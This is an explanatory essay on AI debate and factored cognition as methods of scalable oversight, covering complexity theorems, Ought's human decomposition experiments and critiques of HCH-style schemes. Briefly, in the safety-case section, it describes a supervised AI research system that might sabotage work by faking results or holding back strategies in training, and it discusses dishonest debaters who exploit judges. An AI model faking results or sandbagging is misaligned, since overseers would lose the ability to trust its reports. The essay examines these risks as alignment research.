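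For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of about 20 queries. By its formula, this fits a circuit with roughly as many gates as the input has bits, while a circuit with the cube of that number would need up to 63. Both figures are tiny, but the paper returns to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, and it leaves open how many queries a debate would need if it also had to consult people about their values. The most precise result therefore covers the case where the problem is already decomposed.

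### What the theorem takes as given

The 2023 theorem assumes a program M and shows that a short debate can reach the same answer as running M in full. It does not show that a suitable M exists for a given question. In his post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving lists two assumptions behind complexity models of debate: that M takes too many resources to run in full, and that running it in full would give a safe answer.

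The guarantee depends heavily on the second assumption. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that introduces the 2023 paper, uses the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. A few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for the laws did not notice. Suppose a language model drafts a law with 1,000 clauses. Clauses 40 and 812 are harmless separately, but together they give one official control of a budget. If M checks each clause separately, every step is correct but the conclusion that the law is safe is wrong, and the debate will reproduce that error.

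If M checks every pair of clauses instead, Alice has to write out 499,500 verdicts, but the judge still looks at only one pair. The theorem is most impressive here, because the extra checks add almost nothing to the judge's work. If the trick takes three clauses, M needs about 166 million checks, which the judge can still handle easily. But someone has to know that groups of three matter, and a person has to be able to recognise a dangerous group when they see it.

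Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a version in which Alice proposes the plan herself. If the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, she has to devise a way to find out, justify it step by step, and carry it out. Bob can challenge both the justification and the execution. The researcher no longer has to write the plan, but the theorem counts the honest debater's work only after it has a good plan. The theorem also requires that a person could have checked the justification by going through all of it. Of the four claims, it assumes existence and composition, and it leaves most of discovery out of the calculation.

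The model also makes generous assumptions about the participants. The debaters must predict human judgments very accurately, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit "may attribute too much power" to AI systems. The judge must be reliable on individual steps, since one step that people consistently misjudge could let the wrong side win.

"Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" also discusses the objection that some computations may not break down into steps a person can judge. Its reply relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment is a computation, and so is whatever an AI system does. A version of the AI system's computation in human-judgeable steps should therefore be at most polynomially longer than the original.

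This reply is weaker than it looks. A neural network reaches its answer through a vast number of multiplications and additions, and a judge with a calculator could check any one of them. A debate about those steps could establish that the network output "discard this study", but not that the study is flawed, because none of the arithmetic gives a reason to think so. Christiano's search, which keeps whichever program has predicted best, has the same problem. The theorem requires an M whose answer people have reason to trust, and a faithful record of what a machine did is not enough to give them that reason.

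The post acknowledges that length is also a problem. During training, a language model might learn a shortcut that takes few steps, while a justification that people could check might be as long as the entire training dataset. A "polynomially longer" justification can still be far too long for a debater to write out. Debating the short version and expanding only the disputed step may not help, because it's possible that neither debater knows which step is wrong. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

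### Is the assumption hidden?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this assumption a "key requirement, and limitation" in the introduction to their paper. The models must be able to write out their reasoning in ordinary language, possibly at great length, so that "careful human analysis could have been used to judge that the reasoning was correct". At the end of the paper, they say that very powerful systems may perform computations that have no human-verifiable transcript of manageable length. In the post, the guarantee holds provided that the computation "can be broken down into human-judgeable steps".

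As early as 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* described Ought's work on factored cognition as closely related to debate, because debate also narrows a difficult task down to a claim that is easy to check.

The assumption that questions can be decomposed is easy to miss, though it isn't hidden. It doesn't appear in the abstract of the 2023 paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also omit it from their conference slides, which give an informal version of the theorem covering "any problem solvable by a probabilistic algorithm". In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues say explicitly that amplification assumes people can break questions down. For debate, they emphasize the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they discuss decomposition mostly in a section on reasons to worry. A reader who knows only the headline results could reasonably think that debate needs only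 strong debaters and an honest judge.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives the assumption a definite place in an argument for using a real system. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that has an AI system do research in an isolated data centre, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. The company wants to show that the system will not sabotage the research, for example by faking results. To do so it has to defend four claims:

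- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the share of errors small while the system is in use.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

The second claim depends on decomposition. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of an imaginary process, which they also call M. M includes every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges evaluate every branch. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

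In their introduction, Buhl and colleagues name three key assumptions: the system did not hold back from good strategies during training, the debate avoids obfuscated arguments, and human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. Decomposition appears only later, as one of the conditions for M to be right, which is that the tree structure of the debate must be suited to finding the truth. They list only "theoretical arguments" as support for this condition, whereas they propose trial debates for the quality of human judgment.

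They acknowledge that the condition could fail because some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where "research taste" may be hard to defend step by step. The system in their scenario does AI research, so the difficulty could affect much of its work, even though they have already excluded questions that call for value judgments. Such knowledge could also make training harder, because turning it into explicit arguments might require very large trees.

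Buhl and colleagues worry more about false claims that can be broken down into true subclaims. A debater might define "safe" as "passed the standard tests" in one branch and as "harmless to users" in another. Each leaf would be true, and a judge who saw only leaves would not notice the switch. Cross-examination can catch this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol that their sketch relies on to deal with obfuscated arguments, does not. They hope that a future protocol will combine the two. They also leave some questions for experiments, including whether many questions in AI research will be hard to answer by deductive argument.

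## Ought's experiments with human participants

Ought ran several experiments in 2018 and 2019 to test whether people can break down hard questions. People played every part, including those that AI systems would play in debate or amplification. Ought explains in *What we do and why* (2019) that it used people because machine-learning systems at the time could not yet reason about open-ended questions. In the earlier experiments, participants split up the work of finding an answer, while in the later ones they split up the work of checking someone else's answer, which is closer to the judge's task in a debate.

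### Programming in ten-minute turns

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the main paper on amplification, proposed the earliest of these experiments as a game. A programmer works on a hard problem for ten minutes, then writes a message to another programmer who is new to the problem and also gets ten minutes. New players keep taking over until somebody has the answer. Shlegeris imagined that the players would pass along a list of tasks. For example, the first player might spot three possible approaches, ask three later players to investigate one each, and ask a fourth to read their summaries and choose. He thought the length of a turn would matter a lot, since ten-second turns seemed impossible and two-week turns fairly easy, and that the kind of work would matter too. He guessed that building the visible part of a web app in ten-minute turns would take less than twice as long as usual, but that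 no number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way.

Ben Goldhaber ran the game at Ought from September to November 2018, with help from Owain Evans. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require an insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. A game ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website confirms automatically.

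In all, 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Ought (2018) gave slightly lower figures in its December progress report, with 98 users making 281 attempts over about 47 hours.

The players solved four of the 40 problems in a total of 48 hours. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, no more than one person might have needed. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players, so at ten minutes per player, the other 15 got at most 50 minutes each. A lone programmer with the same time limits would also have left some of the problems unsolved.

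Some individual games are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which still counts as wrong. Seven people made good progress on the mathematics of Empty Chairs but did not finish it.

In the longest chain, 41 players worked in turn on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made a lot of progress, but one line of their program handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and nobody had fixed it by the end. The bug probably contributed to their failure. At ten minutes a turn, they spent nearly seven hours on a kind of problem that should take one person at most an hour and a half. Their failure is much better evidence that dividing the work hurts performance than the overall success rate is, because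 they had plenty of time in total.

One player later recalled that some problems came with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and that reading it could take the whole ten-minute turn. The player made the most progress when somebody earlier had left a job that needed no knowledge of the rest of the problem. For a problem about prime numbers, that job was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. Finding a bug usually isn't self-contained, because the player has to understand both what the program should do and what it actually does.

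The players developed some useful habits. They marked notes with brackets and strikethroughs to show later players what to skip, spent part of a turn tidying up for the next person, wrote tests for individual pieces of code, and kept lists of tasks that were ready to start. Ought thought these ideas were reasonable but did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best.

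### The dispute over the relay

Goldhaber drew almost no conclusion about factored cognition. The groups found the problems hard, but he could not tell whether this was because of the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. Ought adds that the players varied widely in skill and that some could not have solved these problems even alone. Most also needed several turns to learn to leave their work in good order for the next player instead of pushing ahead as far as they could. Goldhaber and Evans had not rigorously compared relay with solo play, so they said only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay.

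John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, considers the relay a plain failure, based on what one participant told him. The participant said that the shared document was mostly useless, that players spent their turns catching up and kept repeating work, and that progress mostly did not accumulate. By this account, somebody, supposedly usually the same person, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth says anyone who has worked in a company would expect this, and he uses it to argue more broadly that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. His post is one of a series he describes as "uncharitable rants", meant to convey his intuitions and not his considered opinion.

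Wentworth says that the participant's story basically matches the published results. The story fits the ten-page documents and the rounds that players spent cleaning up notes, but not Prize Strings, where each player built on the previous player's work. If one gifted player did produce most of the solutions, the four successes are no evidence that the work can be split up, but Wentworth has this detail only secondhand.

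Rohin Shah, who is more hopeful about factored cognition, also expected the relay to go badly. Before anybody played, he wrote a prediction about Shlegeris's example problem, which asks for the smallest cube with exactly five arrangements of its digits that are also cubes. Shlegeris was 75 percent confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Shah expected ten-minute turns to make the work more than 50 times slower, which would mean over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He suspected the group would never finish unless one player was an expert who could solve the problem in a single turn, though he admitted that he wasn't properly imagining the strategies players might develop. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, but found it plausible that even then the fifth player would ignore the first four, see the solution and explain it to the rest, which is close to what Wentworth's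 participant described.

Both men say they would have predicted the outcome, so it gives neither much reason to change his mind. They disagree about how far the players resemble the copies of an AI system that would do the work in amplification. Shah thinks the players could have done significantly better by designing a protocol in advance. Teaching an elaborate protocol to a group of people takes more effort with every person who joins, whereas copies of one model need to learn it only once. Wentworth accepts this point but replies that if shared protocols are what will make such schemes work better than existing organisations, researchers should give high priority to testing them on people now.

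The relay is a poor test of the version of the hypothesis that debate needs. The players started without knowing the solution and had to discover its pieces themselves, whereas in a debate the debaters do this. The relay isn't a close model of HCH either, because players worked one after another on a single shared document, could all read the original problem, and had only the time limit as a reason to divide it up.

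### From splitting the work to splitting the check

In late 2018 Ought ran experiments that forced people to divide a question. It held seven one-hour sessions online, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, the questions were reading comprehension exercises from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Ought's software, Mosaic, showed a single question to each participant, who could answer it or pass subquestions to others. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds for each piece of work.

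An exercise that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the participants finished only a few within the sessions. Ought was still confident that they could learn to solve such exercises reliably with more practice and time. Overall, Ought thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but it warned that the sessions had probably not reached the truly difficult part. It also concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much text each person could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters, would be a better way to keep the pieces small.

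Until March 2019, Ought studied what it calls factored generation, in which participants break down a task to complete it. It then switched to factored evaluation, in which they break down the job of judging a finished answer. Ought illustrates the difference with a question about the nouns in a sentence. Participants have to list the nouns in factored generation, whereas in factored evaluation they have to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

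Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation partly for practical reasons. If experts can already give good answers, and someone can tell those answers from bad ones, nobody needs to reproduce the experts' ability through small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation needed extremely large trees of subtasks for any task of interesting complexity. Ought considered having experts answer whole branches directly, while an adversary looked for places where decomposition fails and chose which branches to expand, but this was already close to factored evaluation.

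The last reason is that a worked example used in training shows a model what to do, but not how bad each departure from the example is if the model can't copy it exactly. A judge who can say which of two answers is better provides this information, and a developer can use it as a reward.

The change to factored evaluation also made the experiments more like debate. The experts know the answer and can look for a good argument for it, so the weak participants no longer have to discover the steps. The experiments then only have to test whether such an argument exists, whether its steps combine to support the answer, and whether there is a convincing rival argument.

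Ought's first factored evaluation game used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read the review each gave an answer, one honestly and the other to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing, and each question started a new game in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. This continued until a judge chose without asking another question. The experts could lie about the review in their own words, but not about what they quoted from it or where the quotations appeared.

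After several months, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that this method works reliably. It had hoped that participants would find good strategies just by trying to win, but many of their ideas relied on quirks of the game or of music reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, which could let the malicious expert win undeservedly. Ought therefore began giving the same task to several people and combining their answers.

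The trees were still too big. One game ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Ought therefore introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path and yield to each other on the others. Debate follows a single path for much the same reason.

One strategy that participants and staff came up with was to have the experts write a complete argument in advance, in a standard format, and then to check it piece by piece. Ought did not think any of its strategies was sufficient, and planned to have its own staff develop better ones and test them on small trees first, which is roughly what it did in its last experiment of this kind.

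### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and their colleagues built a claim tree about each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert.

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to consider the claim either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false.
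2. The same expert built a tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true. The tree consisted of subclaims and short quotations from the review.
3. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals to each step. A rebuttal could only be a quotation, for instance one showing that the first expert had taken a line out of context.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the tree, along with its rebuttals, and gave a probability that the claim in that step was true.

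Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the quotations supported subclaims, which in turn supported the root claim. Some judges saw a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim and all its subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if every subclaim was. This second group was checking what Harth calls the implication, the claim that the subclaims are enough to establish the root claim.

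At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their numbers using a weakest-link rule, which accepts a tree only if every step passes. A step passes if the judgment at a chosen percentile exceeds a chosen threshold. The choice of percentile determines how much weight the most doubtful judges get. The following invented tree has three steps, each with four judges.

| Step | Judgments (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
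|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60.3 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| B | 20, 65, 70, 85 | 21.4 | 53.8 | 67.5 |
| C | 55, 60, 75, 80 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 67.5 |

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, all three steps pass and the method accepts the root claim. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 percent, one sceptical judge makes step B fail, and the method rejects the claim. It also rejects the claim with the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75 percent, although the sceptical judge then has little effect.

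Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed the 49 trees that had at least four judgments for every step. Experts had marked 24 of the root claims as true and 25 as false. At depth 2, these trees had 207 steps, or about four each.

The results are summarised by accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct; precision, the share of accepted claims that were true; and recall, the share of true claims that the judges accepted. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. So for each depth, it looked for the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 percent.

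| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

The first two rows add up to 51 trees and the last to 49, so they do not compare exactly the same claims.

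At depth 2 the judges accepted only one false claim, although none of them had read a review and each saw only a small part of an argument about one. This is encouraging for a method meant to catch false claims, but the judges also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A rule that called every claim false would have reached an accuracy of 0.51.

The weakest-link rule makes low recall hard to avoid. If a true claim has a tree with four sound steps, and each step independently has an 80 percent chance of passing, the tree passes 41 percent of the time. With 100 steps, even a 99 percent chance for each gives the tree a 37 percent chance of passing. Large trees therefore require extremely reliable judgments of each step. In a debate, a dishonest opponent can look for the one step that the judge will get wrong, even though the debate does not have to pass a hundred separate checks.

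### How much depends on the settings

Ought chose the settings in that table separately for each depth after seeing the data, which can make results look better than they are. The depth-0 judges, for example, had no evidence. Their median estimate was 50 percent for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they were right on only 20 of the 51 trees. The fitted settings still gave them an accuracy of 0.55 and perfect precision.

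Ought also reports the depth-2 results under other settings. The number of claims accepted follows from the precision and recall it gives.

| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

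With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, the judges accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones. A precision of 0.60 implies that they accepted eight false claims, but Ought's discussion of the errors, which uses the same settings, counts nine and lists their trees. With nine, precision would be 0.57. The difference is small, but the experiment is also small enough that a single tree changes these figures noticeably.

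Few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy. The best results came from using the 1st percentile of judgments, which is close to the lowest judgment given, so one very doubtful judge could cause a tree to be rejected. Some steps had only four judges, and those with more were more likely to receive a very low judgment. Ought lists this uneven number of judgments among the experiment's flaws.

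The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely. Given the same step and the same quotations, some thought the claim likely and others unlikely. Judges also tended to believe the claims they read, and the average judgment was above 50 percent for most steps, including steps whose claims the experts considered false. Some true claims got high ratings from nearly all judges, but no false claim got uniformly low ratings. Using the average judgment would therefore have let more false claims through.

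The judgments still gave some information about whether a claim was true. When the 25th percentile was used, nine of the trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25 percent, compared with one of the trees for true claims. The judges found a clearly weak step in some bad arguments but not in many others.

### Why the judges went wrong

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, the method made 21 errors by Ought's count, accepting nine false claims and rejecting 12 true ones. Ought later thought the truth of the root claim was doubtful in eight of these cases, so the judges may not have been entirely wrong. Many of the other errors came from leaving out material that the experts could not fit into a small tree.

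One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A reader who sees only these lines can reasonably take the activists for teenagers. The reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, which is fairly clear from the rest of the review. For example, it mentions that one of them is a college graduate. The second expert knew this but found no short quotation that would settle it.

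Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation that supports it and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who saw only q would find the claim more likely than not, while someone who had read the whole text would almost rule it out. A rebuttal could contain only about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over the entire review, which might be 5,000 characters long.

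Missing evidence caused more trouble than misleading evidence. Ought names it, along with overly complex steps, as a reason in eight of the nine cases. One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised what the film said about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described the politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together these seem to prove the claim, but none of them establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was actually pleased that people around the world would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

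Here the fault is in the implication, and the judges who had to check it missed the gap. The second expert could have explained the gap in one sentence, but rebuttals were limited to quotations from the review, and a quotation can't show that an argument about the review is missing something. Ought proposed, but had not yet tried, letting experts make claims in their rebuttals, supported by quotations and open to further rebuttal.

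The judges rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections. The experts chose weak evidence, worded claims poorly or made subclaims more specific than the text supported. Better quality control might fix much of this. Cases with indirect evidence were harder, and Ought counts indirect evidence as a reason for six of the 12 rejections.

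One review, for example, praises a film without quite saying that it is good. One paragraph describes how the heroine, Ruth, puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a pickup truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a man in a bar. The reviewer plainly enjoys all this and sympathises with her. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but a judge who saw only one or two of its sentences would have little reason to think that the reviewer liked the film.

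The short quotations hid context that would have exposed a false claim in the activists' case and supported a true one in Ruth's. Ought expected larger trees to help with such nuances. A larger tree could describe each scene and its tone, but a judge would still have to decide whether those descriptions amount to praise, and the experiment provides no evidence on how well people do that.

### How the design differs from debate

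In debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner. In the Ebert experiment, each judge saw a single step, and nobody combined the steps except by applying the weakest-link rule. This is a stricter test of decomposition than debate requires. A debate judge who had read both the claim about China and the rest of the argument might have noticed that something was missing.

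The design was also harder on the honest side. Unlike a debater, the second expert could not explain an objection in words, respond to the first expert or press on the weakest point over several turns. Several false claims got through for this reason, so their success is weak evidence of how a debate over the same claims would have gone. However, the experts who defended false claims were Ought employees writing arguments for an experiment. A trained debater that stands to gain from winning might produce much more convincing trees, and the experiment did not measure how well the judges would handle those.

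Ought called the analysis exploratory and claimed only that factored evaluation, in a still brittle form, can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. It did not claim that deeper trees work better. The results did not show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly, even though some judges at depth 2 had more text to read. Ought also did not expect the results to apply to claims in general, because the experts were told to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support well, and the claims stayed close to what the reviews said.

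Some participants also judged more than one step of the same tree, which may have given them context they were not supposed to have. Ought tried to avoid such assignments and discarded judgments from people who said they had been affected. Because the judges disagreed so much, Ought suspected that the task was unclear and suggested starting again with a simpler one, such as judging arguments about arithmetic.

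Ought hoped to eventually show that trees of depth 5 do better than trees of depth 2, and that judges can check claims about whole collections of books. But it had already ended its factored evaluation experiments when it published these plans. Ought then built Elicit, at first as a tool for forecasters, and used language models in its later work on splitting up reasoning.

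## The objection that hard problems need their context in one mind

Ought's relay players were strangers with ten minutes each, so their failures may reflect inexperience. Some critics of factored cognition expect similar failures from skilled people who have worked together for years. They think hard problems often require one mind to hold a lot of information at once. The information may all be easy to write down, but if each person knows only a small part, nobody notices how the parts affect each other.

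An engineer described this problem from experience in a 2022 online discussion. A team of ten can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but on the engineer's teams people had to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understood much of the project. At one job, the engineer read the data sheets for lasers and chips, sketched the algorithms and worked out what the users needed, without being the best at any of these tasks. The best way to solve a problem with the laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away once somebody realised that the users wanted something slightly different. The engineer thought the project would fail if the ten people were replaced with a hundred, each with a tenth of the time.

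Suppose the device measures distances with laser pulses. The laser can fire 1,000 pulses per second, but the software needs 200 pulses for an accurate reading and the customer wants ten readings per second. The design therefore needs 2,000 pulses per second, twice as many as the laser can fire. A laser specialist would look for a faster laser. Someone who also knows the software might find an algorithm that needs only 80 pulses per reading, which reduces the requirement to 800 pulses per second.

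### Wentworth's case against splitting up problems

The engineer was responding to John Wentworth's deliberately one-sided post, which also criticised the relay game. Wentworth's argument has three premises.

The first argument is that organisations are bad at dividing up intellectual work. Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and guesses that factored cognition appeals mostly to people who have never had a non-academic job at a company with more than a dozen employees. He asks readers to test this guess against their own experience but offers no data.

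His second premise is that good intentions do not solve the problem. Defenders of HCH say that everyone in it would be trying to help, whereas real bureaucrats compete for influence. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats are decent people who are already trying to help but lack coordination. In his essay *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he gives the example of a car dealership whose marketing department advertises particular cars without the sales staff knowing which ones, so nobody can help a customer who calls about one. The two departments don't sit together or talk much, and the sales staff would need the information in a different form anyway, so this happens without anyone hiding anything. In another example, biologists have large amounts of data and hard problems that econometricians may already know how to solve.

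The third premise is that a plan to make AI safe by splitting up problems fails if there is even one subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial. Wentworth accepts that people can split some problems well, as in assembly lines and competitive markets, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But the plan would have to split a great many problems, and then split the pieces. If one subproblem in 500 were impossible to split well, a plan with 1,000 independent subproblems would avoid all such cases only about 14 percent of the time. This assumes that the plan cannot work around an obstacle, but engineers who cannot buy a faster laser can sometimes change the algorithm.

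One commenter objected to the first premise, saying that groups regularly achieve things that individuals cannot, and that nearly all start-ups that sell for over $100 million have more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can obviously do more in a month than one person, because they work a hundred times as many hours, but that the question for factored cognition is whether they can do so when nobody does a large share of the work. He also thinks that companies hire because they are valuable, rather than becoming valuable because they hire. As he recalls, Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

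Another commenter estimated from a handful of mostly programming projects that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people work ten times as fast as one. If that is roughly right, splitting up work is wasteful but still useful. Amplification can work despite this waste, because a team of copies needs to be only slightly better than one copy. But the people on these projects presumably spent weeks or months learning about them, as the engineer's colleagues did. The evidence from companies, on both sides, is mostly about people who have time to learn the context, so it is of little use for judging workers who have 15 minutes.

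### Would identical workers with one goal do better?

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, doubts that experience with companies carries over to HCH. Economists' theories about why people form large firms instead of trading services as independent contractors assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, Dai argues, most of the costs of doing business with each other would disappear from the theories, which would then struggle to explain why large firms exist. The copies in HCH all want the same thing, so they may avoid the main cause of trouble in human organisations.

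Wentworth read some of the same research and drew a different lesson. He thinks a major difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. People with different interests have a reason to exaggerate their own contributions, but credit is hard to assign even when everyone is honest. People with a shared goal also still benefit from prices, which show how much something costs somebody else.

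One participant supported this with a story about a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic. The residents often spent hours a week negotiating over what each of them could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. This tax saved them most of the negotiating, even though they already trusted each other to report honestly.

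Dai accepted that prices help in cases like this, but pointed out that HCH has unlimited free labour. Its members can negotiate for hours, so learning each other's costs may not be a serious problem for them. People with different interests also have a reason to misstate their costs, which prevents some trades that would benefit everyone. Human organisations have both problems, so Dai asked how Wentworth could know that learning costs would still be a problem if people didn't have different interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly weren't trying to grab credit, and that they still had plenty of coordination problems.

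This is some evidence that shared goals are not enough, but these start-ups did not have unlimited labour either, so it doesn't show that a group with both would fail. Dai is himself sceptical of HCH, for this and other reasons, but he complained that Wentworth was too confident or had not explained his position well enough.

Rohin Shah expects copies of an AI system to do better than an office full of people, both because they can share a protocol and because they are identical, which gives them less reason for office politics. Wentworth asked why simulated humans would behave better than real ones. Shah was imagining an AI system with roughly human skill that is just trying to do its task, without a person's other wants. He thinks training such a system is probably the hard part, but a separate problem from organising its copies.

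Shah also pointed out that an amplified system could be far larger than any human organisation and use strategies that no such organisation could. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. They might start to improve at some enormous size, but one could say that about almost any failing method. Shah conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the smaller one.

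Shah and Wentworth agreed that a small team of their own copies would do better than one copy alone. Shah expected a group of his copies to do much better, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and improve it. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would do "way better" than he does, and that a large group would do fine mainly because it wouldn't use very many of them. He could also imagine a society of his copies working in small teams, discussing ideas on forums and offering rewards for solutions. Members of such teams could keep the context of a problem in their heads for months, which HCH does not allow.

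### Messages that spread because they are persuasive

Wentworth has another argument, which applies even if labour is free and everyone means well. Suppose a person deep in the HCH tree ignores the question they were given and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each person above passes the message on if they find the argument compelling. If two such messages reach the same person, that person has to choose between them. The messages that reach the top will tend to be the ones people find hardest to ignore, whether or not they are true.

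The size of the tree makes this worse. In a tree of 10³⁰ people, if only one in a million wrote such a message, there would be 10²⁴ messages that could reach the top. Wentworth adds that even well-meaning people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers. Leaving it out makes an answer more convincing, so the answer spreads further.

One commenter suggested that people in the tree could devote 90 or 99 percent of their work to designing incentives, inspecting each other's reasoning and training themselves to think well. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do this work too, and that it is about as hard as the original problem. He was more hopeful about letting people run experiments, because a test can stop a persuasive falsehood. Shah agrees that persuasive messages could become a major problem, but he doesn't think real organisations provide good evidence that such messages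 are enough to make teams worse than individuals.

### Yudkowsky's bureaucracy of one-day workers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already asked in 2018 how a group could understand something that none of its members do. MIRI published his criticism of amplification with Paul Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines people who live for one day and pass messages to each other without knowing the overall plan. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's story, someone who speaks only English follows rules for handling Chinese symbols to produce replies that make sense to Chinese speakers. Yudkowsky thinks the whole room may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like.

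He thinks the good intentions of people in a bureaucracy could be just as useless. If they carry out small parts of a computation they don't understand, they can't tell whether it is doing good or harm. As a test case, he asks how any number of people who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope of the error changes as the network's weights change. A network with a million weights has a million times a million second derivatives, so the method calculates only their combined effect in one direction at a time. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would let somebody without calculus use the method in a design. He doesn't see how a group of such people could do so except by following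 rules that together implement a smarter mind, which none of them would understand.

Christiano replied that he does not assume that a system made of good parts must be good. He thinks AI systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimisation, and he hopes to combine weak agents without introducing these. He agreed that amplification fails if it can improve only through a dangerous kind of search. He said their dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

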